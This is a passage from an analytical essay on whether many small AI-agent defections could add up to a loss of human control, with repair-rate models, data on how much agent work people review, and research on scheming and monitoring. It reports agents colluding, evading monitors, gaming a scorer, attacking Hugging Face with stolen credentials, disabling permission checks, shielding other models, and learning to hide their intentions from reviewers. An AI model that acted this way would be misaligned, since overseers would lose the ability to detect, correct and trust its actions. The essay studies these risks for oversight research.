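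Schneier and Thickstun disagree less about how the agents behaved than about how to interpret it. Schneier also says that agents "are not trying to be malicious" and calls the gym booking a perfect example of a wish granted in the wrong way. The table supports both men on this point, since most of the agents in it were doing their jobs too single-mindedly.

Publicity explains only part of the record. It might affect which cases a company releases and how it describes them, but it can't account for posts by annoyed software developers or tests by a government institute. Disclosure has also caused problems for OpenAI, which has had to notify dozens of organisations and has received a subpoena from California's attorney general.

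The evidence better supports the specification reading, but that settles less than it seems to. An agent that breaks a clear rule to finish a task has still defected, and it may leave an account open or a monitor off whether or not it had any use for them. The specification reading does give us a reason to expect little follow-up once the task is done, which supports the nuisance view.

Reports rose sharply between October and March, but since then the daily peak has risen only from 10.5 to 11.3. Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory was rating a growing share of incidents as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment, although most still did no significant harm. This rating measures how an agent behaved, so a brazen lie can be rated as severe even if the user fixes the problem in a minute.

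### Rates per hour of agent work

To choose between these readings, people would first need to know the number of defections per hour of agent work. They would have to count defections in a random sample of complete logs, since a sample of flagged logs contains only what the monitors already catch. They would also need separate counts for each model and kind of task, made with the same method every month. A falling rate on ordinary work would support Thickstun's reading, especially if clearer instructions removed most of the remaining defections, as they did in many of the shutdown experiments. A rate that rose with each new model despite clear instructions would be strong evidence against it.

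The rate alone would not decide between the accumulation view and the nuisance view. The number of lasting effects outstanding at any time depends on four quantities:

*outstanding effects = hours worked per month × defections per hour × share that leave a lasting effect × average months before somebody removes it*

Suppose agents work 10 million hours a month and defect once every 10,000 hours, or 1,000 times a month. If 2 per cent of those defections have effects that last five months, the number of lasting effects present at any time levels off at about 100. If agents two years later defect half as often per hour but work four times as many hours, that number levels off at about 200, doubling despite the lower defection rate.

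Little of this data is public. The last quantity is the hardest to estimate. Known times to detection range from 15 minutes for the outside chatbot to 72 days for a made-up tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions the Philadelphia case. Removal can begin only after detection. To measure how long it takes, somebody would have to go back to a sample of known defections after one, three and six months and record which effects remained.

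AI companies hold most of the data such a study would need, because they can see what their agents do and for how long. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Current disclosures fall far short of what such a study would need. In Manifold's review of 59 incidents, only 12 per cent of the reports fully identified the model and version involved, and fewer than a quarter fully explained the cause. Even if a company published how many hours each model had worked, outsiders could not match a defection to those hours without knowing the model's version.

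## Whether correction can keep pace

The number of outstanding effects levels off if people keep removing the same share of them in each period, however many there are. An insurer with two forgotten servers and a full audit team can manage this. It may struggle if its agents also leave behind disabled monitors and unreadable programs, because these make the next fault harder to find or fix. A short calculation shows how much this difference matters. Its equations and numbers are illustrative and don't come from the literature on AI risk.

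### The same starting point, two outcomes

Let *D* be the stock of uncorrected effects across an economy, *a* the number of new ones that arrive each year, and *k* the repair rate, or roughly the share of the stock that people remove in a year. The stock then changes at the rate

*D′ = a − kD*

On the nuisance view, repairs increase with the stock of unrepaired effects until they match new arrivals. The stock then settles at *a/k*, where *a* is the number of new effects each year and *k* is the fraction of the stock repaired each year. If *a* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, the stock settles at 20. Doubling the arrivals would raise it to 40 and have no worse effect.

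Now suppose that accumulated effects also weaken correction, so that the repair rate falls steadily as the stock grows and reaches zero when the stock is *K*:

*D′ = a − kD(1 − D/K)*

While the stock is small, the two equations give nearly the same result. As it grows, repairs per year first rise, because there is more to fix, then fall, because fixing gets harder. Repairs peak at *kK/4* a year, when the stock is half of *K*. If more than *kK/4* new effects keep arriving each year, repairs never catch up, as in the accumulation view.

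With *k* at 0.5 and *K* at 100, the peak is 12.5 repairs a year.

| New effects a year | Stock settles at, if correction never weakens | Stock settles at, if correction weakens | Stock runs away after a shock past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| 12 | 24 | 40 | 60 |
| 13 | 26 | No stable level | No shock needed |

At ten arrivals a year, the stock settles near 27.6 and looks like a stable nuisance. But if a war or a long power failure pushed the stock past 72.4, it would keep growing after the emergency ended, because the remaining capacity for correction could no longer handle the usual ten arrivals. At 12 arrivals a year, the margin is much smaller, since a shock only has to lift the stock from 40 to 60.

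At 13 arrivals the stock has no stable level, but it can take decades to grow out of control. Starting from zero, it reaches 40 in about 12 years. It then takes about 31 years to get from 40 to 60, because repairs nearly match arrivals, and at its slowest it grows by half a unit a year. It reaches 100 after another 12 years. Anyone whose count was off by a few per cent could easily mistake the middle period for a plateau, so a long period of little growth is weak evidence for the nuisance view.

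Early action also requires a much smaller cut in arrivals in this example. When the stock is 55, cutting arrivals from 13 to 12 a year is enough to bring it down again, but at 80, people would have to cut them below 8. Better correction would also work, since doubling *k* from the start would let the stock settle at about 15 even with 13 arrivals a year.

Correction therefore keeps pace as long as *kK/4* stays above *a*. If defections doubled every year along with the number of agents, arrivals would rise from 10 to 12.5 in about four months. To keep up, the repair rate would have to double every year too.

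The equations treat all effects as alike, but a disabled monitor hinders correction far more than a forgotten server does. They also assume a single stock, even though disordered records at one insurer don't stop a hospital from auditing its own agents. They omit that people usually tighten controls after a bad year, which would raise *k*, and that people can take drastic measures such as shutting down a whole class of systems. A stock of *K* means only that ordinary correction has failed, which may or may not be a decisive threshold.

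The runaway depends heavily on the assumption that repair can fall to zero. If some auditors always kept working, so that the repair rate never fell below 0.1 a year, the stock would settle at 130 even with 13 arrivals a year. It would still be a nuisance, though a much larger one.

A single repair rate also hides the effects that nobody ever finds. Suppose ten new effects appear at even intervals each year, and nine last three months while one lasts forever. No more than two or three of the short-lived effects exist at any time, but the number of permanent ones grows by one every year without limit. Christiano's low-stakes condition assumes that such permanent effects don't occur.

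### How much people still review

AI companies publish some of the best evidence on changes in how quickly defections arise and are repaired. Anthropic confirms in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues (November 2026) call this process "handoff" and divide it into three parts: agents take over AI research, the review of that research, and decisions about what to do next. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors without human direction, review or authorisation. The companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

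Anthropic and OpenAI now delegate much of their technical work to AI. According to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. An agent leads a task if it does most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result.

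More agent work gives people more to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also says its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Any step that people keep will therefore slow everything else down, and a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to hand that step to AI as well.

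People at Anthropic read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agent activity) that its monitors flag each week. Pistillo and colleagues took these numbers from two company documents, a study of the pace of AI development by the Anthropic Institute and Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. A security blogger's close reading of the Risk Report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also puts the number read at about 50 a week.

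People therefore read one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 company report that people reviewed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions.

These ratios probably sound worse than they are. Other AI systems filter out false alarms first, so the 50 transcripts that people read are the ones that looked most serious. If the filter works well, people may be reading nearly everything they need to. But Anthropic has not tested the filtering and human review extensively, and its figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

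Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. This example is less alarming than it looks, because people currently read 50 flags a week but may be able to read many more in an emergency, and 5,000 extra flags would add only 5 per cent to what the automatic filter already handles each week. A surge would be dangerous if it included thousands of flags serious enough to pass the filter.

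*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says in its summary that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The detailed discussion does not go as far. It finds that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, including whether to release a model, and it calls decision-making the least advanced part of handoff.

Human approval may still be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer decisions than that. Even so, a manager who nearly always follows an agent's recommendation is a weak check on it.

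### Whether AI reviewers catch more than people would

Reading 50 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. No company will hire that many, so without AI reviewers most agent activity would go unreviewed. An AI monitor could be much less perceptive than a person and still catch far more defections, because it reads more transcripts.

There is some evidence that AI review works. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which AI review of the model's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. An automated monitor also flagged the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in just 15 minutes. A person began to look at the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so most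 of the delay came after a human was involved.

Monitoring coverage is uneven, though. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checks 25 per cent of the consequential actions that its common coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which agents use tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all occurred in this less-monitored traffic.

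At that rate, the monitor has a one in 500 chance of seeing any particular act. If agents do the same thing 500 times, it has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance. Sampling is poor protection against a single disastrous act but much better against frequent small defections of the same kind. This supports the nuisance view, provided that people who find one instance then look for the others.

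The earliest of Anthropic's incidents during evaluations went undetected for roughly three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. In the equation, repairing every effect after three months would mean a repair rate of four a year, eight times the rate in the example. But Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and without that prompt the delay could have been much longer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses the episode to question the company's assurance that its monitoring would notice badly misbehaving models.

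In another case, staff discovered the problem from the damage it caused. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to launch helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but according to ai.rud.is, the company can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

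Agents might also evade monitors deliberately. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, particularly if both are versions of one model, and adding more monitors with the same blind spots would help little.

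The most direct way to compare AI and human reviewers would be to test both on the same planted faults. American airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo Research has planted faults to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of planted faults that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers, along with the time between an agent's action and the repair. Together, these numbers would give a fair estimate of *k*.

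There is less evidence on whether accumulated effects weaken correction. An agent that removes its own monitor does weaken correction, and the missing record of the deleted jobs made it harder for Anthropic to work out what had gone wrong. But most of the known gaps came from people's choices, such as low sampling rates and old instructions that nobody had reviewed. For 11 months, a setting that turned off filters for biological misuse on contractors' traffic also turned off the record of what those filters would have flagged, and no agent was involved. The evidence that companies leave correction weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that small defections weaken it further.

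### Faults that pass to the next model

Replacing old models ought to remove many faults. If the insurer's claims agents habitually skip human review, they should stop when their developer replaces the model they run on, unless the new model has the same habit. Regular replacement could therefore keep the repair rate high even if people overlooked most individual defections.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that handoff could undo this advantage. Agents already write research code, generate and filter training data, and help judge which of a new model's answers to reward. A misaligned agent with these jobs could select examples that teach its own aims, slow down research meant to remove those aims, or sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company would then put a misaligned successor to work on the next generation, and the successor would be more capable than the agent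 that corrupted it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

The number of faults in a cycle of this kind can level off. If each generation inherits half of its predecessor's faults and adds ten of its own, the number settles at 20. If each generation inherits 90 per cent, it settles at 100. The number grows without limit only if each generation inherits all of the faults or makes the inherited ones worse. Severity also matters, since the same fault could do more damage in a more capable model.

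The evidence that agents would interfere with later models comes mainly from experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested advanced models as agents in high-stakes simulations, and some of the models mislabelled transcripts to influence downstream outcomes. If a company trained a new model on such labels, the interference could affect that model too. Anthropic lists the poisoning of future models' training data among its eight routes to catastrophe, although it rates the overall risk from misaligned models as low.

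Deliberate inheritance requires an agent to care about a later model's aims, identify examples that would affect them, and avoid detection by the people and monitors checking the data. Most agents in reported incidents seemed to be trying only to finish their tasks, and such an agent has no obvious reason to care about its successor's aims.

A model can pass a fault to its successor by accident much more easily than by design. If a model that exaggerates its results also grades the answers used to train its successor, it may reward exaggeration without planning to. thezvi argues that the failures leading up to the attack on Hugging Face incidentally corrupted part of OpenAI's training process, and criticises Anthropic's risk assessment for focusing on intentional harm. An accidental fault may be easier to find because nobody is trying to hide it, but people still have to test for it.

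### Christiano's fork

Retraining removes a fault only if the system learns the right lesson from it. Christiano imagines a series of ways a system could earn approval it doesn't deserve. It might flatter the person judging its work, write code that interferes with the judge's tests, create false logs or break into a server to hide an error. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, and what people would think of the result no longer matters.

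When people discover one of the smaller tricks, they will penalise it, and Christiano expects a capable system to recognise that the trick was a mistake from its own point of view. The system then faces what he calls a "fork in the road" between behaving well and avoiding only the kinds of bad behaviour that people are likely to detect. Both policies escape punishment, so penalties alone give the system no reason to choose one over the other.

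The number of detected defections doesn't show whether retraining has stopped agents from defecting or only from getting caught. Suppose agents commit 100 defections a month and monitors detect 80. After retraining, the monitors detect none. The agents may have stopped defecting, or they may have dropped the 80 and kept the 20 that nobody noticed. They may also still commit 100 but hide them all. The company sees the same result in each case. In the last case, retraining has lowered the repair rate, because monitors now miss every defection.

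A system on the bad branch may also gain little from small defections. Christiano thinks systems are fairly unlikely to move gradually from small offences to large ones, because half-measures that people can correct are a losing strategy. The accumulation view holds only if systems keep committing small defections that people miss or fail to repair.

In a 2025 experiment, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to consider a set of rules against covert action. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This suggests that training can correct such behaviour, but the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and behaved better when it did. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

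In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning during coding tasks, and penalised the model when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer stated this intention in its reasoning. The experiment penalised stated intentions, so it doesn't show that penalising the cheating itself would have the same effect.

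Work from 2026 mostly shows how hard it would be to notice the bad case. "Hacker-Opus", a deliberately misaligned model, got past standard tests, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Anthropic has also disclosed that models' reasoning accidentally influenced their rewards during the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Webull, an investment platform, reports that this affected at least 2.7 per cent of training episodes and that new controls should cut it below 0.1 per cent. The accident created some of the same pressure that taught OpenAI's experimental model to conceal its intentions, but Anthropic's models didn't necessarily learn to do the same.

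METR's success in automated review with GPT-5 depended on reading the model's reasoning. If training teaches models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, AI reviewers will catch less misbehavior no matter how many transcripts they read.

As a partial safeguard, Christiano suggests treating some small failures as evidence and not training on them. He worries about "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct", where a system learns to avoid the particular failures people catch without learning to behave well in general. A company could apply his advice by keeping one monitor entirely separate from training. If the monitors used in training began detecting fewer defections but the separate one did not, the system would probably have learned to hide its defections.

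## Whether separate systems would push in the same direction

Uncorrected defections threaten human control only if most of them weaken it, and some might strengthen it. Suppose one of the insurer's agents hides a payment that it should have sent for review. A second agent reads files it has no permission to open, finds the payment and tells a manager. Both agents have defected, but the second defection has undone the harm of the first.

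The effect of many small defections depends more on the balance between those that weaken human control and those that strengthen it than on their number. Imagine 10,000 defections, each of which raises or lowers human control by one unit. If a coin toss decides each direction, the total typically ends up within about 100 units of where it began. If 55 per cent of the defections weaken control, the total falls by about 1,000. Anyone who argues that small defections would add up to a loss of control therefore has to explain why systems with different aims and no shared plan would tend, even slightly, to weaken it.

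### A common interest in less oversight

The usual reason to expect separate systems to push in the same direction is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Suppose three companies each use an AI agent, one to settle insurance claims, one to plan delivery routes and one to search for new drugs. Each agent could get more done with an extra server, and each loses time whenever a person checks its work. If each takes a little more computing power and avoids a few checks, oversight shrinks at all three companies, even though none of the agents knows the others exist.

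The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He distinguishes two claims that writers often treat as one. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

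The argument for a takeover requires an even stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, which is that many agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Agents can seek some power without seeking that much, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. But the argument requires systems so misaligned that they hardly mind disempowering people, or want something else enough to outweigh their reluctance.

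Thorstad thinks the known examples fall far short of this. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove that most goals favour keeping options open, but Thorstad argues that their theorems do not establish the catastrophic claim either.

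Minor defections need a much weaker motive than a takeover does. An agent might keep a server against the rules because it values finishing its work slightly more than obeying them, without valuing power above human life. Thorstad allows that he may himself bend his scruples "from time to time", and an agent that would never infect anyone might still break small rules, as an otherwise honest clerk might take home a pen. His critique therefore weakens the case for expecting a deliberate takeover much more than the case for expecting widespread minor defections.

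An agent with scruples of this kind might stop pilfering if it realised that the combined thefts were endangering human control. But an agent that keeps one server knows only about that server, so its scruples may never affect what it does.

Thorstad's distinction is still a problem for the accumulation view, because nobody has shown that most agents pursue even small amounts of power. Many faulty goals, like the love of keys, have no particular connection to oversight. In most of the real incidents described earlier, the agents seemed to be trying to finish a task. Such agents all have a reason to avoid whatever slows them down, which often includes human checks, but they may lose that reason once the task is finished.

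### Rivals that expose each other

Systems that want the same resources also have a reason to fight over them. Some writers describe an extreme case in which each system wants to use everything in reach for its own purpose. Such systems would all be enemies, and a system would even be an enemy of its own successor if developers had changed the successor's goal. Each would have a reason to expose the others, both to remove a competitor and to win people's trust.

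Waiting would be risky for these systems. Suppose one of them has a 1 per cent chance of overpowering humanity, that this chance doubles every year, and that the system must then defeat a growing number of equally strong rivals. Its chance of final victory is roughly its chance of overpowering humanity divided by the number of contenders. If the number of contenders triples every year, its chance of final victory falls by a third annually, so it does best to strike immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. People would then see a string of failed attempts. If the number of contenders grows by only half each year, its chance of final victory rises by a third annually, so it does better to wait.

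Systems that defect in small ways are seldom competing for the same thing. An agent that keeps a server without permission at one insurer takes nothing from an agent that does the same at another. Even when agents compete, their conflict may not help the people overseeing them. If two agents at one company keep taking servers from each other, neither gains much, but the company's inventory ends up with two sets of errors. Competition restores human control only if it leads one system to report another or to repair what the other did.

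Agents with different owners may expose each other's misconduct more reliably. An insurer's agent has good reason to expose a garage's agent that inflates repair bills, because the insurer pays those bills, but it has no such reason to report that the garage's agent has been skipping the garage's own reviews, since that costs the insurer nothing.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues formally that competition and other incentives would protect people. He assumes a superintelligent system that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his first model, the system needs humans' zinc, which it can buy or steal. If it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it. Unpunished theft is the best outcome for the system, trade is second best, and punished theft is worst. The system therefore trades if it expects punishment,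 and it should expect punishment whenever the humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it.

Thompson then weakens the humans' position in stages. If people can't punish the system but can move to a rival, the system takes less, because taking too much would drive away the people whose output it depends on. If there is only one system and no escape, a patient system still leaves people part of what they make, because taking too much would reduce what they produce later. If the system also has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only enough to survive, and the system must compensate them in advance for anything more. People fare worse at each stage, but the worst outcome can happen only if they can't credibly punish the system, can't leave it, and the system is short-sighted.

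The zinc model predicts that agents will refrain from large thefts but commit small ones, at least until automated audits make small thefts cheap to investigate. If investigating a stray server costs the insurer $500 and the server costs $40 a month, it loses money by investigating any theft that would have ended within a year. An agent that expects this will keep the server.

Being able to switch suppliers also protects customers only if the alternatives behave better. The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but switching would not have helped if Claude and the other models shared the fault it wanted to escape. Thompson's results mostly concern how well people live, and people who hand over part of their output to a patient AI autocrat might live fairly comfortably without any say in their future. Barnett's argument that AI systems would rather trade than fight has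 the same limitation.

### Copies that fail alike

Competing AI systems can check one another only if they differ. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, so a situation that leads one copy to defect will often lead the others to defect too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, but they give no data on how strong the effect is.

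Correlation can change the pattern of defections without changing the average. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system each skip a human review on one day in a hundred. If they do so independently, about 100 skip a review on any given day, and the number rarely leaves the range from 70 to 130. If a single trigger, such as a confusing software update, causes all the skips, there are none for 99 days and then 10,000 in one day. Auditors who can handle slightly more than 100 skipped reviews a day would keep up in the first case. In the second, they would barely clear one backlog before the next arrived.

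Ten thousand identical failures in one day are hard to overlook, and a single change to the model may fix them all. Correlation between systems makes noticeable faults easier to correct, but it makes a hidden fault worse because the fault is present everywhere the model is used.

Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three developers account for most of businesses' use of language models, though it doesn't count agents separately. Models from different companies may also share habits, because their developers use similar training methods. But the strength of a habit can vary between models. In Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests, for example, some models ignored stop requests far more often than others.

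Christiano thinks correlated faults are most dangerous because of what AI systems would expect of each other. He isn't very worried about one misbehaving system among many, since the others would oppose it or alert people. While a takeover is impossible, every system would lose by trying one, so they all behave. Once they could succeed by acting together, each has reason to try if and only if it expects the others to try.

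This creates two stable situations, which Christiano compares to the position before and during a revolt or coup. In one, every system behaves because the others would crush it if it didn't. In the other, humans have no control, and the systems no longer deter one another. A war could move the world from the first to the second by making it harder for people to notice and respond to misbehaviour. So could a cascade, in which a few systems misbehave, human control begins to look weak, and more systems join in. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors it would take to start one. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of per cent.

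His account differs from the accumulation view because there might be almost no minor defections until everything failed at once. Minor defections would matter mainly as signals, because an agent that sees others break even trivial rules without consequences learns something about how well people are keeping control.

### How isolated agents began to cooperate

An attack in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether agents that start without a shared plan will develop one. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did instead. It draws on six days that the three, from METR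 and Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI examining the records.

On 8 July an agent decided its task was impossible to solve as intended. It had noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting messages the same way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

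The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not found the flag in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

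On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers release private files. The share of agents on the message board that were taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and about 700 joined in all. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

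The main motive the investigators found was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal this. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This weakens the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer about tumours, because most of these agents could also tell right from wrong and went ahead anyway.

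Instrumental convergence explains some of this behaviour. Agents with different tasks all sought internet access, passwords and control over their own records. It doesn't explain why some risked their own tasks to help others, although recruiters chose agents with little to lose. OpenAI suggests that training was partly responsible. It trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases they improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced that behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

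The agents' similarity probably helped too. Most of them ran on one unreleased model. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were near-copies with similar tasks.

The agents had also cooperated before. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in the same package store. Staff found an improvised message board after an alert on 27 June, but let the test continue. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages. Testing resumed the next evening, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one five hours earlier.

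The conditions were unusual, however. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, it found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The agents also shared a server and a problem. An insurer's agent and a hospital's agent would usually share neither, though both may use the same public websites and code libraries.

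Even so, the scale of the cooperation surprised people who study such risks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls expecting that agents would do little more than occasionally come across each other's files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

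The nuisance view covers only minor, uncoordinated defections, so it doesn't cover seven hundred agents attacking a company. It is also much less reassuring if uncoordinated agents tend to cooperate whenever they find a way to communicate. In the view's favour, cooperation can make agents easier to notice. OpenAI investigated and replaced the package store because heavy traffic from agents had crashed it on 4 July. The agents also cooperated badly at times. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another accidentally posted under a different agent's name. Within hours of that mistake, some agents had begun signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them.

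These findings have limits. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI to read most of the records.

### Whether models report one another

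AI systems can keep each other in check only if some of them expose the others. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader quotes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another reader says the agent that found the credentials vetoed a plan to deceive people. Both agents showed some restraint, but staying out of an attack or blocking part of it does not alert a human.

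Other evidence suggests that models can be lenient towards each other. In the University of California study that Fortune reported, models acted to preserve other models. The Hugging Face investigators saw a milder version of the problem when they used GPT-5.6 models to analyse the records. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. One AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose, but the summaries would still have misled an overseer who relied on them.

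A test by OpenAI suggests that separate systems might not all push in the same direction. OpenAI has a reviewing model that checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. The company tried it on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. The reviewer was also in an easier position than the agents on the board, because it had no task of its own to finish and no peers asking it for help.

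Whether a model reports misconduct may depend largely on its role. Models seem fairly willing to flag misconduct when that is their job, and much less willing when they share a goal with the agents involved. If so, people can't count on rivalry to make AI systems police one another. They would have to assign some systems to monitor others and keep those monitors separate from the agents they check.

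### Findings that would favour each side

Knowing more about agents' motives would help settle whether their defections have a common direction. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives drove the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. If the cause is usually local, such as an impossible task, developers could remove much of the common tendency by fixing their tasks, which would favour the nuisance view. Both instrumental convergence and the accumulation view would have much stronger support if models from different companies, with different jobs, avoid oversight even when their tasks are possible and their instructions are clear.

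Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents from several developers unrelated tasks for different owners, along with access to a shared channel they were not supposed to use. If the nuisance view is right, most of the agents should ignore the channel, report it or compete with each other. If they used the channel to help each other avoid checks, that would support the accumulation view. Repeating the experiment with copies of a single model would show how much the cooperation depends on similarity.

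Researchers could also take a random sample of real defections and check whether each one left people more or less able to see what their agents were doing and to stop them. The insurer's snooping agent would count as strengthening oversight, because it exposed a hidden payment. Defections probably weaken oversight more often than they strengthen it, so a sample that leaned slightly that way would be unsurprising. If almost all the defections weakened oversight, few of their effects would cancel out, and competition between AI systems would do little to protect people from the combined effect.

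## Whether there is a threshold that small losses can cross

Even if nearly every small defection weakened human control, people might still be able to repair the damage. The accumulation view depends on there being a threshold past which they could no longer restore control. The philosopher Toby Ord seems to rule out reaching such a threshold through small steps. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, he treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...".

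Ord's claim is partly a matter of definition. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe from his 2020 book *The Precipice*: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That definition doesn't mention an event. A sudden catastrophe can also have many small causes, as when a bridge falls after decades of rust. Kasirzadeh points out that Ord himself describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices.

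### Kasirzadeh's slow collapse

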